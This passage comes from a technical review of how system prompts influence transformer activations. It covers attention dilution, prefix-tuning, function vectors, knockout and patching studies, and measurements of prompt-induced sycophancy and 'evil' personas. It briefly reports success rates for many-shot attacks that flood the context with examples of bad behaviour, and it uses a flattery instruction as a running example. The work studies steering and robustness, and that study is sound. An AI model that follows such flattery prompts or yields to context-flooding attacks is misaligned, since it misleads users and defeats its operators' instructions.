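Suppose instead that $s$ and $\mathbf{o}_P$ are steady but $\mathbf{o}_C$ varies. The head's outputs at two positions then differ by $(1-s)$ times their original difference, so a share of 0.2 brings the outputs 20 percent closer together. Adding a constant vector can't do this. The map from $\mathbf{o}_C$ to $(1-s)\,\mathbf{o}_C + s\,\mathbf{o}_P$ is affine, like the maps that Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted, so dilution is one possible source of what they measured.

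### Dilution over a long response

Each token of the response adds to $W_C$. If a twelve-token instruction and 48 other tokens all have equal scores, the instruction's share of the attention is 0.2. After a thousand more tokens with the same score, its share is 12/1,060, or about 0.01. A steering vector with a constant coefficient doesn't weaken this way, so a vector fitted to the prompt's effect on short responses may have a larger effect than the prompt would near the end of a long one.

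The scores need not stay equal. To keep a share of 0.2 while $W_C$ rises from 4 to 19, $W_P$ has to rise from 1 to 4.75. Weights are exponentials of scores, so each prompt token's score has to rise by only $\ln 4.75 \approx 1.56$, and every further doubling of $W_C$ requires another 0.69. A query that closely matches the instruction can therefore restore the share far into a response. Heyman and Vandeputte observed that large shifts occur at recognisable places, such as the ends of sentences, which would fit a head whose queries occasionally match the instruction this closely. $W_C$ may also grow more slowly than the text, because a token whose score is 5 lower than another's has less than one percent of the other's weight. Flattery already in the response may also make more flattery likely.

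Scores can compensate only up to a limit. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved a result for whole transformers rather than single heads in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They showed that, for any fixed transformer, if answers grow longer and the prompt grows more slowly, for example with the square root of the answer's length, the prompt's effect on the average log-probability per token of a given answer shrinks towards zero. The prompt may still have a strong effect on the opening words.

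A single head shows why. With a fixed vocabulary and fixed weights, attention scores in the usual designs stay within some range, say from $-B$ to $B$. If $n_P$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of tokens in the two groups, then

$$s \le \frac{n_P\, e^{B}}{n_P\, e^{B} + n_C\, e^{-B}},$$

which goes to zero as $n_C$ grows. The bound can take a long time to bite. With $B = 5$ and a twelve-token prompt, it still allows a share of one half when the rest of the text has about 264,000 tokens. The theorem thus establishes that a short prompt must fade eventually, but it doesn't tell us that one fades within a response of ordinary length.

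Conversely, Yu and colleagues proved that if the prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model is almost equally likely to give a particular answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. The prompt's share is then so large that the difference between the questions has little effect. They also showed that some transformers avoid both problems when the prompt's length stays proportional to the answer's.

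### From one head to the whole network

A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the prompt's direct effect on the attention output is

$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \sum_{h} s_h\,(\mathbf{o}_{P,h} - \mathbf{o}_{C,h}).$$

The heads have different queries and keys, so their shares differ. Even if every head contributes a fixed direction, the direction of their sum can change from one token to the next. Suppose one head always pushes along (1, 0) and another along (0, 1). If their shares are 0.3 and 0.1 at one token and 0.1 and 0.3 at the next, the total changes are (0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3), which have a cosine similarity of only 0.6. The sum is simpler if a few heads with similar contributions dominate it, but only experiments on individual heads can establish whether they do.

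The MLP comes next. Write $\mathbf{u}$ for the residual stream that would enter it if the response token could not attend to the steering prompt in this layer. The local shift at the layer's output is

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{loc}} = \boldsymbol{\delta} + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) - \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{u}).$$

The MLP isn't linear, so the same $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ can produce different shifts at different tokens. For example, an MLP might output $3\max(0,\, x_2 - 0.1)$ in the first entry and zero in the second, where $x_2$ is the second entry of its input. With $\boldsymbol{\delta} = (0, 0.2)$, a token at $\mathbf{u} = (0, 0)$ crosses the threshold of 0.1 and shifts by (0.3, 0.2). A token at $\mathbf{u} = (0, -1)$ stays below the threshold, so it shifts by only (0, 0.2).

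In the layers above, the split still holds, but only for a head's direct read of the prompt in that layer. The streams of the question and response tokens have already shifted, and their queries, keys and values with them. Let $\mathbf{o}'_C$ be the head's output from these shifted tokens alone, and $\mathbf{o}_C$ its output in a run that never contained the prompt. The total change in the head's output is

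$$s\,(\mathbf{o}_P - \mathbf{o}'_C) + (\mathbf{o}'_C - \mathbf{o}_C).$$

The first term is the local shift. The second is the effect of changes in lower layers, and it can easily be larger. With $s = 0.2$, $\mathbf{o}_P = (0, 1)$, $\mathbf{o}_C = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{o}'_C = (0.6, 0.3)$, the first term contributes (−0.12, 0.14) and the second contributes (−0.4, 0.3). Applying the one-layer formula to the unsteered $\mathbf{o}_C$ would give (−0.2, 0.2), less than half of the true change of (−0.52, 0.44).

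### Linear attention

The complications within a single head come from the softmax, as a simpler kind of attention makes clear. In its plainest form, linear attention uses the dot product of query and key directly as the weight, with no exponential and no division by a total. Leaving out $W_O$, the output is

$$\sum_{j} \mathbf{v}_j\,(\mathbf{k}_j \cdot \mathbf{q}) = M_P\,\mathbf{q} + M_C\,\mathbf{q}, \qquad M_P = \sum_{j \in P} \mathbf{v}_j \mathbf{k}_j^{\top}, \qquad M_C = \sum_{j \in C} \mathbf{v}_j \mathbf{k}_j^{\top}.$$

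The prompt adds exactly $M_P\,\mathbf{q}$. If the prompt comes first in the text, $M_P is a fixed matrix, regardless of what the user asks or how long the response becomes. The rest of the text doesn't dilute the prompt's term or otherwise influence it. Attempts to fold a prompt into a model's weights are based on this idea.

The added vector still varies with the query. For a prompt of one token with key (1, 0) and value (0, 1), a query of (2, 5) gives (0, 2) and a query of (−1, 5) gives (0, −1). The prompt therefore acts as a steering vector whose coefficient varies and can be negative. A longer prompt can supply up to one direction per token. In a deep network, the prompt has already shifted the queries in the upper layers, so the fixed matrix describes only one layer at a time.

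Linear attention is simpler but less capable than softmax attention. *On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning* (2023) studied one-layer models on data in which only a few tokens are relevant to the answer. It proved that, in this setting, softmax attention with a trained prompt can express more than linear attention with one, and that training can produce a prompt that picks out the relevant tokens.

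### What a trained prefix can change

Researchers have debated the consequences of the softmax split mostly for prefix-tuning, which replaces the words of a prompt with trained vectors. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) added a few positions before the text and trained the activations at those positions in every layer, keeping the model's weights frozen. With GPT-2, they trained only 0.1 percent as many parameters as the model has and roughly matched full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, at describing tables in sentences. With BART, prefix-tuning scored 35.05 on news summaries and fine-tuning scored 37.25, measured by overlap with a reference summary. Prefix-tuning did better on average when training data were scarce.

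An ordinary prompt at the start of the text is equivalent to one particular prefix, made of the keys and values that its words produce, so limits on prefixes also apply to such prompts. One limit is that a prefix always takes some attention, because the exponential in the softmax is always positive. In general, therefore, no setting of the prefix leaves the model exactly as it was. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which classifies 382 methods, accordingly places prefix-tuning among those that extend the network and have no setting that reproduces the original model.

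Petrov, Torr and Bibi derived a more serious limit in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023). A prefix multiplies the attention on every content token by the same factor, $1 - s$. If a position divides its attention among three content tokens as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a prefix with a share of 0.2 changes these to 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, still in the ratio 6 : 3 : 1. Changing the query and key matrices, as fine-tuning does, can produce any ratio. In a first-layer head of LLaMA, an early language model from Meta, they confirmed that the attention pattern over the content was the same with and without a prefix after rescaling.

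They concluded that a prefix can only bias a layer's output in a fixed direction. But by their own formula, a prefix of one vector moves the output towards a fixed point, $\mathbf{o}_P$, so the direction of movement depends on where the output starts. With a longer prefix, $\mathbf{o}_P$ can itself move, because the query changes how attention is divided among the prefix vectors. In practice it may not move much. In GPT-2, with a trained prefix of ten vectors, the first layer divided its attention among the ten in nearly the same proportions whatever the input, so they acted as one vector. In the third layer, the attention on three of them varied considerably. The first-layer result supports the steady $\mathbf{o}_P$ that a fixed substitute requires, at least in one layer of one model. A prompt made of words might behave differently.

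#### Eliciting skills and learning new ones

Petrov and colleagues tested the practical effect on small transformers. They trained a model with one layer and one head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did correctly 91 percent of the time. Full fine-tuning then got it to sort in descending order with 85 percent accuracy, but using a one-vector prefix instead gave zero accuracy. The head had learned to attend to small digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that.

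A prefix did much better at selecting a skill that the model already had. Petrov and colleagues trained a model with four heads on four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one to each digit and adding two. The input didn't indicate the task, so without a prefix the model did each about a quarter of the time. With a suitable prefix, it did the chosen task 90 to 98 percent of the time. The attention layer's outputs for different inputs fell into separate clusters, one for each prefix. The researchers suggest that the layer works out all four answers in parallel and that the prefix's bias leads the MLP to pick one. Steering prompts probably work in a similar way, since a prompt that asks for flattery mostly relies on an ability the chat model already has.

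In a 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks, a prefix reached 93 percent on a combination of two of them, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, but only 1 percent on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small correction to chosen weight matrices, learned the counting task to 92 percent in a four-layer model, while a prefix with as many trainable parameters scored zero. This complicates the explanation, because Petrov and colleagues applied LoRA only to the MLPs. It left the query and key matrices unchanged and, like a prefix, could change attention only through what it passed to later layers. The difference must come from how each method can act on the content, and they emphasise that a prefix interacts with each content token only through a single attention score.

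The ratios stay fixed only in the lowest layer that has a prefix. By the next layer, the prefix has changed the content tokens' queries and keys. Suppose the first layer's outputs for tokens A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and its output for the token attending to them is (1, 0). If the second layer scores pairs by a plain dot product, A scores 1 and B scores 0. Now add a first-layer prefix with $\mathbf{o}_P = (0, 3)$ and a share of one half at all three tokens. The outputs for A and the attending token become (0.5, 1.5), and the output for B becomes (0, 2). B now scores higher than A, 3 to 2.5. Petrov and colleagues derived this effect and noted that it is still more limited than what fine-tuning can do, because each new term in the score depends on the content of only one of the two tokens.

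How much a prefix can achieve also depends on the model. The 2023 paper constructs a transformer in which one trained vector can specify any mapping from an input token to an output token, by storing the whole mapping as a lookup table. The sequel, *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024), examines whether prompting can change a model's behaviour arbitrarily. Yu and colleagues count it among several positive results that rely on specially designed transformers. The weights learned in ordinary training limit what a prefix can do. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) found that trained prefixes could steer even networks with untrained weights, but could not optimally adapt a model trained to predict coins of every possible bias to a task where the coin was one of two known coins. Observed flips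 narrow such a model's estimate towards a single value, while the new task requires it to keep two values possible.

#### The trade-off between prefix and input

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, disputed that fixed attention ratios explain the poor results of prefix-tuning on newer models. They describe the prefix's contribution as a bias that depends on the query, and they put the blame on the softmax total. A long prefix crowds out the input, and a short one fades beside a long input. (Their printed formula for the weights leaves the input tokens out of the denominator. This must be a slip, since the prefix's share would then always be one.)

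Wang and colleagues compared attention maps from the final layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, on one example from each of two datasets, as evidence that prefixes change attention. The patterns over the real tokens differed clearly, even after rescaling. This agrees with the two-layer calculation by Petrov and colleagues but doesn't test their result for the lowest layer. Wang and colleagues also measured how similar the activations in layer 18 of a Qwen model were to those of the original model, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.82 to 0.80 as the prefix grew from 16 to 32 to 64 vectors. They treat this as a sign of changed attention patterns, but giving the prompt a larger share of attention would change the activations even if the ratios of attention among the real tokens stayed the same.

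The remedy takes the prefix out of the softmax. It leaves the head's ordinary output at full strength and adds the product of a trained matrix and a transformed query, much like $M_P\,\mathbf{q}$ in linear attention. With one training example per class, Llama 2 7B Chat reached 45.2 percent at labelling emotions in online comments with this method, compared with 36.2 percent with LoRA and 5.6 percent with an ordinary prefix. A Qwen model reached 37.3 percent with this method, 26.8 percent with LoRA and 21.2 percent with an ordinary prefix.

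These results make the trade-off a plausible cause but do not isolate it. The new method removes the competition for attention, but it also replaces a few keys and values with a freely trained matrix, and either change could explain the gain. Keeping an ordinary prefix and fixing only its share of attention would separate the two. The low scores may also reflect training difficulties, since Li and Liang found that optimising a prefix directly was unstable.

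## Finding which tokens and heads carry the prompt

The softmax split gives the change in a head's output for any prompt share, but it doesn't identify which heads attend to the prompt. It also covers only what heads take directly from the prompt's own tokens. Suppose a system prompt contains an instruction to flatter the user, who proposes eating nothing but dessert. The instruction can affect the fiftieth token of the reply by three routes. Heads at that position can attend directly to the instruction. They can attend to a relay token that already carries information from it, such as a word of the question, a punctuation mark, or a chat-template turn marker. They can also attend to the 49 tokens already written, which may be flattering because of the instruction. If most of the effect passes through a few tokens and heads, a small substitute is more likely to reproduce it.

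### Separating the three routes

Attention knockout tests how much the output depends on direct attention to the instruction. Researchers set the attention scores between chosen positions to minus infinity, as the causal mask does for later tokens, and measure how the output changes. If they block attention from every response position to the instruction, in all heads and layers, the instruction can still affect the output only through relay tokens and earlier response text.

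Researchers often use activation patching to find relay tokens. They run the model with the instruction, save the activation at, say, the question mark, and copy it into a run without the instruction. If the second reply becomes flattering, that one activation was enough to cause the change. Knockout tests whether a route is necessary. The two methods can give different results because, when two routes carry the same information, removing just one may not change the reply.

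Researchers can isolate the effect of the generated words by swapping the text. They can insert the flattering text from the other run into the run without the instruction, or insert neutral text into the run with the instruction, and check whether the continuation follows the instruction or the inserted text. But even when the words are identical, the response tokens' activations still differ between the runs. These tokens can therefore also act as relay tokens, which only knockout or patching can detect.

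Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* that information computed at one token's position can reach later tokens only in a higher layer. In a model with 36 layers, information can therefore make at most 36 hops from token to token through activations, too few to pass through a 500-token response one token at a time. To influence the whole response, the prompt's information must either travel by attention that reaches back over many tokens at once or pass through the generated words. Words avoid the limit because each new one brings the result of the top layer back to the bottom as an embedding.

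Researchers can also test heads by ablating them, which means replacing a head's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Using the average removes whatever is specific to the current text but keeps the output at its usual size, so later layers receive more normal input than they would with zeros. Ablation shows that a head matters, but not which tokens it drew on.

### Function vectors and task vectors

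The best-known method for finding heads comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They studied prompts made of worked examples, such as pairs of antonyms followed by a new word. Their method compares correct prompts with versions that have shuffled answers, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task.

They first ran the model on many correct prompts for a task and averaged each head's output at the last token, giving a vector $\bar{\mathbf{a}}_h$ for head $h$. Next they ran a shuffled prompt, replaced the output of one head with its average from the correct prompts, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose:

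$$\mathrm{effect}(h) = p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ \text{head } h \text{ set to } \bar{\mathbf{a}}_h) - p(\text{right answer} \mid \text{shuffled prompt}).$$

If the shuffled prompt gives "cold" a probability of 0.10 and the replacement raises it to 0.16, the head's effect is 0.06. Todd and colleagues repeated this for every head, averaged over tasks and prompts, and ranked the heads. In GPT-J, an open model with 448 heads, they kept the best ten, which were mostly in the early-middle layers and attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

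$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_{h \in \text{top ten}} \bar{\mathbf{a}}_h.$$

They added $\mathbf{v}$ to the residual stream at the last token of a prompt with no examples, about a third of the way up the layers. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 percent. With shuffled examples in the prompt, it rose from 39.1 to 90.8 percent. Adding the average of the whole residual stream instead gave only 9.5 percent without examples and 79.5 percent with shuffled ones, so selecting heads made a large difference. In Llama 2 70B, a vector from 100 heads raised accuracy without examples from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. These tests used only questions the model had answered correctly when given ten examples.

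The ranking compares correct prompts with shuffled ones, but the function vector $\mathbf{v}$ is a sum of the chosen heads' outputs with no baseline subtracted. It is not quite a prompt-induced shift, because it also includes anything those heads output regardless of what the examples demonstrate.

In the same month, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, described a related vector that doesn't require choosing heads. Their prompts had the form "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →". They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, so that the vector couldn't contain the answer, and saved the activation of the final arrow at a middle layer. They then ran the model on only "Corn →" and replaced the arrow's activation with the saved one. Across 18 tasks, this kept about 80 to 90 percent of the accuracy the models reached with examples, compared with 10 to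 20 percent without examples or the vector.

Hendel and colleagues also put the two sources of information in conflict. They left examples of one task in the prompt and patched in the arrow's activation from a different task. In one pair, the examples showed the past tense and the patched activation came from the "-ing" task. The model performed the patched task 77 to 95 percent of the time across three such pairs. So above the patched layer, the arrow's activation mattered much more than any further attention to the examples. But the answers were one token long, and the arrow is the position that predicts that token, so these results don't show how the examples would affect the hundredth token of a response.

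*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared function-vector heads, the ones Todd and colleagues ranked highest, with induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Ablations in 12 models showed that learning from examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models.

Ranking heads one at a time can still miss those that matter only in combination. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) therefore trains a mask over all the heads at once, with a penalty that keeps the selected set small. Patching can also transfer something other than the task. As controls for this, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches the same heads from a prompt with the same rule but different tokens, and separately patches an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

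### Instructions in text-only models

Steering prompts are more often instructions than lists of examples, and instructions have no answers to shuffle. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, therefore replaced the shuffled prompts with three kinds of uninformative prompt: text sampled from the model itself, ordinary text, and instructions for other tasks. They kept the rest of the method the same. In the best models, the resulting vectors raised accuracy on prompts without instructions from below 20 percent to above 50 percent.

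But the top heads for instructions and for examples were mostly different. The two lists of the 20 highest-ranked heads shared seven in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. The top heads for instructions also had much smaller individual effects, which suggests that the effect of an instruction is spread across more heads. A few heads may therefore capture less of an instruction than of a set of examples.

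Even for one task, function vectors depend on the prompt's format. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found in *Causality ≠ Invariance* that those from open-ended and multiple-choice versions are nearly perpendicular. Other features may carry over between prompts. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies heads whose outputs, when converted into words, describe the task. For a prompt about the capital of Japan, some of these heads give words like "cities".

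Two text-only studies locate instructions in tokens rather than heads. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2, an open family of models, on instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." They copied the activation of the instruction's final full stop onto a filler token in a run that contained only the question. The right answer moved up the model's ranking of possible next tokens, so the full stop already carried information from the instruction's earlier words before the model reached the question.

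Bigoulaeva and colleagues saw the largest improvement when they patched two layers together, such as layers 3 and 7 in one task. The improvement was more than the sum of the improvements from patching each layer alone, so testing one layer at a time would underestimate each layer's effect. This might also apply to heads, although Bigoulaeva and colleagues tested only whole activations.

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, measured the layer at which later tokens stop depending on the instruction's key word. A typical prompt listed "fruit: mango, metal: iron" and asked for the fruit. They replaced the activation of "fruit" in the question with that of "metal" from a matching prompt, one layer at a time. In three Llama models, this often changed the answer to "iron" in the lower layers, but almost never did above a certain layer. By that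 layer, the later tokens must already have received the relevant information from the key word.

In the 8-billion-parameter model, they also patched the last token of the prompt. This had almost no effect in the lower layers and changed some answers in the upper ones, though never as many as patching the key word. Pola and Balasubramanian interpret this as a weaker, compressed form of the instruction. But if the patched token predicts the answer, replacing its activation at the top layer should replace the answer too. Further template tokens after the patched one might explain the discrepancy.

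In a long response, unlike these one-word answers, each new token has to get the information again through attention. Even if one position stops using the key word by layer 15, the next position may attend to that word in its lower layers.

*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares methods that increase attention to the instruction during generation, for instance by adding a fixed amount to the instruction's attention scores in every head. These methods can improve instruction following, which suggests that the model can use a larger prompt share. They don't measure how much an unmodified model relies on the direct route, because a boost in every head may also strengthen the relay tokens.

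In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a text-only knockout on tokens the model had already written. They used attention weights to estimate how much information passes through each token between a maths question and the final answer. Punctuation, line breaks, variable names and operators scored highest. They then blocked attention to a fifth of the tokens in the reasoning of Qwen3-4B-Base and had the model regenerate the rest. The answer changed in 45.9 percent of cases when they blocked the highest-scoring tokens, 29.5 percent when they blocked random tokens and 14.9 percent when they blocked the lowest-scoring ones. Blocking a fifth of the tokens is therefore disruptive even when they are chosen at random, but the differences between the three results suggest that some tokens carry much more information than others.

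### Fuller traces from vision-language models

The most complete traces of how a prompt's information moves through a model come from vision-language models, which turn an image into tokens and process them along with the text. Researchers can vary the image and the instruction separately, which makes it easier to tell what information an activation patch has transferred. All the results in this part come from such models, and none establishes how a system prompt about tone or character would influence a long text-only response.

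Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Anchor*, gave models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, with an instruction about which to use. They blocked attention between groups of tokens, three layers at a time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, blocking attention from the response to the picture or passage made little difference, but blocking it from the instruction's tokens to the picture or passage shifted the model towards the wrong source. In the deeper layers, blocking attention from the response to the instruction sharply reduced the share of correct choices. Information from the picture and passage seems to collect at the instruction's tokens, and the result then passes from there to the response.

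The instruction's tokens were close to the response, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether position alone explained this result. They cut the path to a neighbouring instruction about format, "Answer the question with a single word", and this had little effect. Blocking 5 percent of the heads they had identified substantially reduced the models' ability to use the right source, while general visual and language abilities remained.

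A system prompt can't be a convergence point like this, because it comes before the question. Information from the two can only meet at tokens in the question or after it.

Gandikota and colleagues traced, head by head, how Qwen3-VL-8B matches a word in the prompt to part of an image. Each image was a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question was "What is the letter inside the star?" They designed pairs of runs so that each kind of information that could be copied between them would produce a different letter. Sixteen heads at the word "star" matched the word to the correct panel. Copying their outputs from another run changed the model's answer to the letter in the panel that the other run had selected in 85.9 percent of cases. Copying the outputs of sixteen random heads from the same layers did so in at most 0.1 percent.

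The model produces its answer at a later token, a colon, so information about the chosen panel has to reach that token. Gandikota and colleagues found 16 relay heads that carry it. When they blocked these heads' attention from the colon to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8 percent of cases, compared with 99.8 percent when they blocked random heads. To test whether the relay heads were sufficient, they replaced only these heads' values at the word "star" with values from a run in which a different panel had been patched in. The answer changed to match that panel in 89.0 percent of cases. Few studies test both necessity and sufficiency on the same heads.

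If several panels contain the shape, the model lists their letters. Each letter after the first depends on both the question and the letters already written. The comma after a letter holds the model's place in the picture. When Gandikota and colleagues copied the layer 20 activation of a comma, from a run that had already written one letter, to the colon in a run that had written none, the model skipped a panel in 91.0 percent of pairs. The model works out its place again from the written letters each time rather than passing it from comma to comma, which would use up the layers.

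*Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies a behavior closer to sycophancy. The researchers asked models to describe, for example, four waterlilies in a picture of three. They ablated one head at a time by replacing its output with an average, and ranked heads by how often the model then switched from the prompt's number to the true one. They then ablated the three top-ranked heads together in Qwen2-VL and the top ten in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro. The table gives the percentage of responses with each number, and some responses gave neither.

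| Response and condition | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt's number, no ablation | 42.6 | 56.5 | 64.1 |
| Prompt's number, random heads ablated | 37.8 | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| Prompt's number, chosen heads ablated | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10.2 |
| True number, no ablation | 45.7 | 37.7 | 30.5 |
| True number, chosen heads ablated | 77.8 | 70.7 | 70.9 |

Ordinary counting didn't get worse, and the same heads also affected false statements about colour. Several of the most important heads were in the first layer, where no token has yet received information from another, so these heads must take the number directly from the prompt's words. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL use the same language model with different visual parts, and they shared five of their ten highest-ranked heads. The heads may therefore work similarly in text-only models, but a number is simple to copy, and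 a request for flattery might depend on more heads.

### What attention weights and knockouts miss

Measuring where attention goes is not enough to find the route, because a head's effect on the output also depends on the values it collects and on what later layers do with them. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) inserted different messages into a model's context and measured how often the model then abandoned its task. Only a conversational message affected this rate, although a scrambled message received the most attention. The study averaged attention over all the heads in one layer, so it could have missed a single head that mattered.

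The same problem arises for individual heads. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) ranked heads in vision-language models by where they attend and by what they add to the residual stream, and the two top-100 lists shared only 35 to 47 heads. Attention can still be decisive in particular heads. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) injected a concept vector at one position in a text-only model, which then reported the vector's position. Redirecting the attention of one or two heads to another position made that position the most frequent report in all three models. This is stronger evidence than a high attention weight because the researchers changed the attention and observed the result.

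Attention sinks make the weights even harder to interpret. In many models, the first token, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, receives a large share of the attention from later tokens, often regardless of its content. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) explain in *BOS Summary* that this token can attend only to itself under the causal mask, so its activation contains nothing about the prompt. Suppose a head gives 0.70 of its attention to the marker, 0.06 to the instruction and 0.24 to everything else. Counting the marker as part of the system prompt would raise the prompt share from 0.06 to 0.76. Blocking attention to the marker would also be misleading, because the softmax would spread the 0.70 over the remaining tokens, which could disrupt the head even though no information about the prompt was lost.

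Knockout can also miss information that has already moved to a relay token. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) varied the order of the question and the picture in prompts to Qwen3-VL-8B, and blocked attention from the answer position to the question in all 36 layers. This lowered accuracy by 5.6 percentage points when the question came last, but barely changed it (up 0.4 points) when the question came before the picture. Blocking an equally long random stretch of text had almost no effect in either order.

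In the second result, the question placed first could still influence the answer, because it had changed the activations of the picture's tokens and the answer position could attend to those. Abhinandan and colleagues note that their knockout removes only the direct route, which is also why it lowers accuracy only partially when the question comes last. Also blocking the tokens in between from attending to the question would be much like deleting it. The indirect influence didn't make up for the distance, since the model scored 27.0 percent on a strict benchmark with the question first and 35.1 percent with it last. A system prompt is similarly separated from the response by everything the user writes, though user text may relay an instruction better than a picture relays a question.

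### Adding a dedicated route

If the ordinary route for prompt information is weak, a better one should help. Zhu and colleagues turned the attention sink into a relay token, without any training. At one layer, while the model processes the prompt, they let the first token attend to all the others. Later tokens, which attend to it anyway, can then pick up a summary of the prompt. In four vision-language models, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points over the same step-by-step prompting alone. These gains are about as large as the standard deviations of the scores. The method also improved results in text-only models.

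Li (2026), in *System-Prompt Anchoring with Cross-Attention Layers*, inserted new cross-attention blocks between a model's existing layers and trained them. In each block, every position after the system prompt has a query, but the keys and values come only from the system prompt. The user's text therefore adds nothing to the softmax total, so a long conversation can't dilute the system prompt inside the block. The original weights stay frozen, and the model's ordinary attention still operates.

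Li tried ten arrangements in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that a few blocks in the later layers generally worked best for their size. Li then trained one of the arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B. The main baseline is an adapter of the same size, trained on the same data but without a route to the system prompt. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better except in the last column, which gives the success rate of attacks that fill the context with examples of bad behaviour.

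| Model | Short instructions (IFEval) | System prompt before long text (Long-IFEval) | System prompt over several turns (SysBench) | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 71.2 | 41.4 | 60.8 | 10.0 |
| With added route | 69.1 | 33.9 | 58.6 | 25.0 |
| With adapter only | 61.7 | 31.8 | 42.3 | 38.1 |

The added route is clearly better than the adapter but worse than the unmodified model on all four measures. Training on the new data seems to have damaged instruction following, and the added route prevented part of the damage. The results are therefore little evidence that the ordinary route was too weak to begin with.

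The route that the user's text can't dilute beat the adapter by 7.4 points on short instructions, but by only 2.1 points when 4,000 to 32,000 tokens followed the system prompt. If dilution were the main cause of the decline on long inputs, this advantage should have grown with the length of the text. Something other than the prompt's shrinking share may therefore account for much of the decline, although Li trained each version only once, on data that contained no texts of that length.

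## Measuring the shift and training a substitute for the prompt

Tracing finds the tokens and heads that carry a prompt's information, but a substitute for the prompt has to reproduce the change they cause. Heyman and Vandeputte measured that change in three chat models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took prompts that bring out character traits from Persona Vectors, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues, and evaluated three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (here, making things up). For every token and layer, they computed the length of the shift, $\|\Delta\|$, which measures how far the prompt moved an activation but not in which direction.

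### Where and when the prompt acts

Heyman and Vandeputte found that the length of the shift varies greatly between tokens, whereas constant steering would give it about the same length at every token. In layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, a sycophancy prompt strongly shifted some response tokens and barely affected others. The other traits and models gave similar results.

They also looked at which tokens had large shifts. In one example, a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial, and the model replies that it agrees wholeheartedly. The largest shifts were at sentence markers and at what they call branching points, where the response could become more or less sycophantic. This seems reasonable, because the model hardly needs an instruction to produce some tokens. For example, the tokenizer splits "wholeheartedly" into "whole", "heart" and "edly", and the first two make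 the third easy to predict. But they identified these places by inspecting examples, so the evidence for where large shifts occur is weaker than the evidence that shifts are uneven.

*Where Steering Signals Come From* also found that activations from just before a behaviour appears are important for steering. It kept the steering method fixed and varied only the activations used to build the vector. Vectors from the last token of an instruction and question, just before any response, succeeded 47.6 percent of the time, averaged over three models. Vectors averaged over the text of answers that already showed the behaviour succeeded only 19.8 percent of the time. Both figures use the best layer and strength found for each vector. The study then improved on ordinary contrasts by taking the activation at a point where the behaviour was about to appear and subtracting the activation from a matching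 text without the instruction or examples. This difference is essentially the shift caused by the prompt at a single, well-chosen token.

The local shift is also uneven across layers. In all three models, Heyman and Vandeputte found layers with almost no local shift except at the first few tokens of the question, alternating with layers where the prompt acts on many tokens. In the latter, the tokens with the largest shifts are mostly the same from layer to layer. The early question tokens might be relay tokens, which would explain why they shift even in layers where other tokens barely do, but nobody tested this by blocking them.

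The accumulated shift begins to level off near the layer that works best for single-layer steering. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the steering layer was the last layer with a large local shift or the layer just after it. Chen and colleagues had chosen the steering layers for two of the models by testing. They hadn't tested Llama-3.2-3B, so Heyman and Vandeputte picked layer 16 for it themselves, which makes the three combinations with that model weaker evidence. The match is still what one would expect, because a vector added too early can't supply what later layers still take from the prompt, and few layers remain to act on a vector added too late.

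These measurements of size contradict Assumption 3.2, that every token's shift has the same length, but they don't test Assumption 3.1, that the shifts share one direction. The evidence on direction comes from training a substitute limited to one direction and checking how well it does.

### How the substitute works

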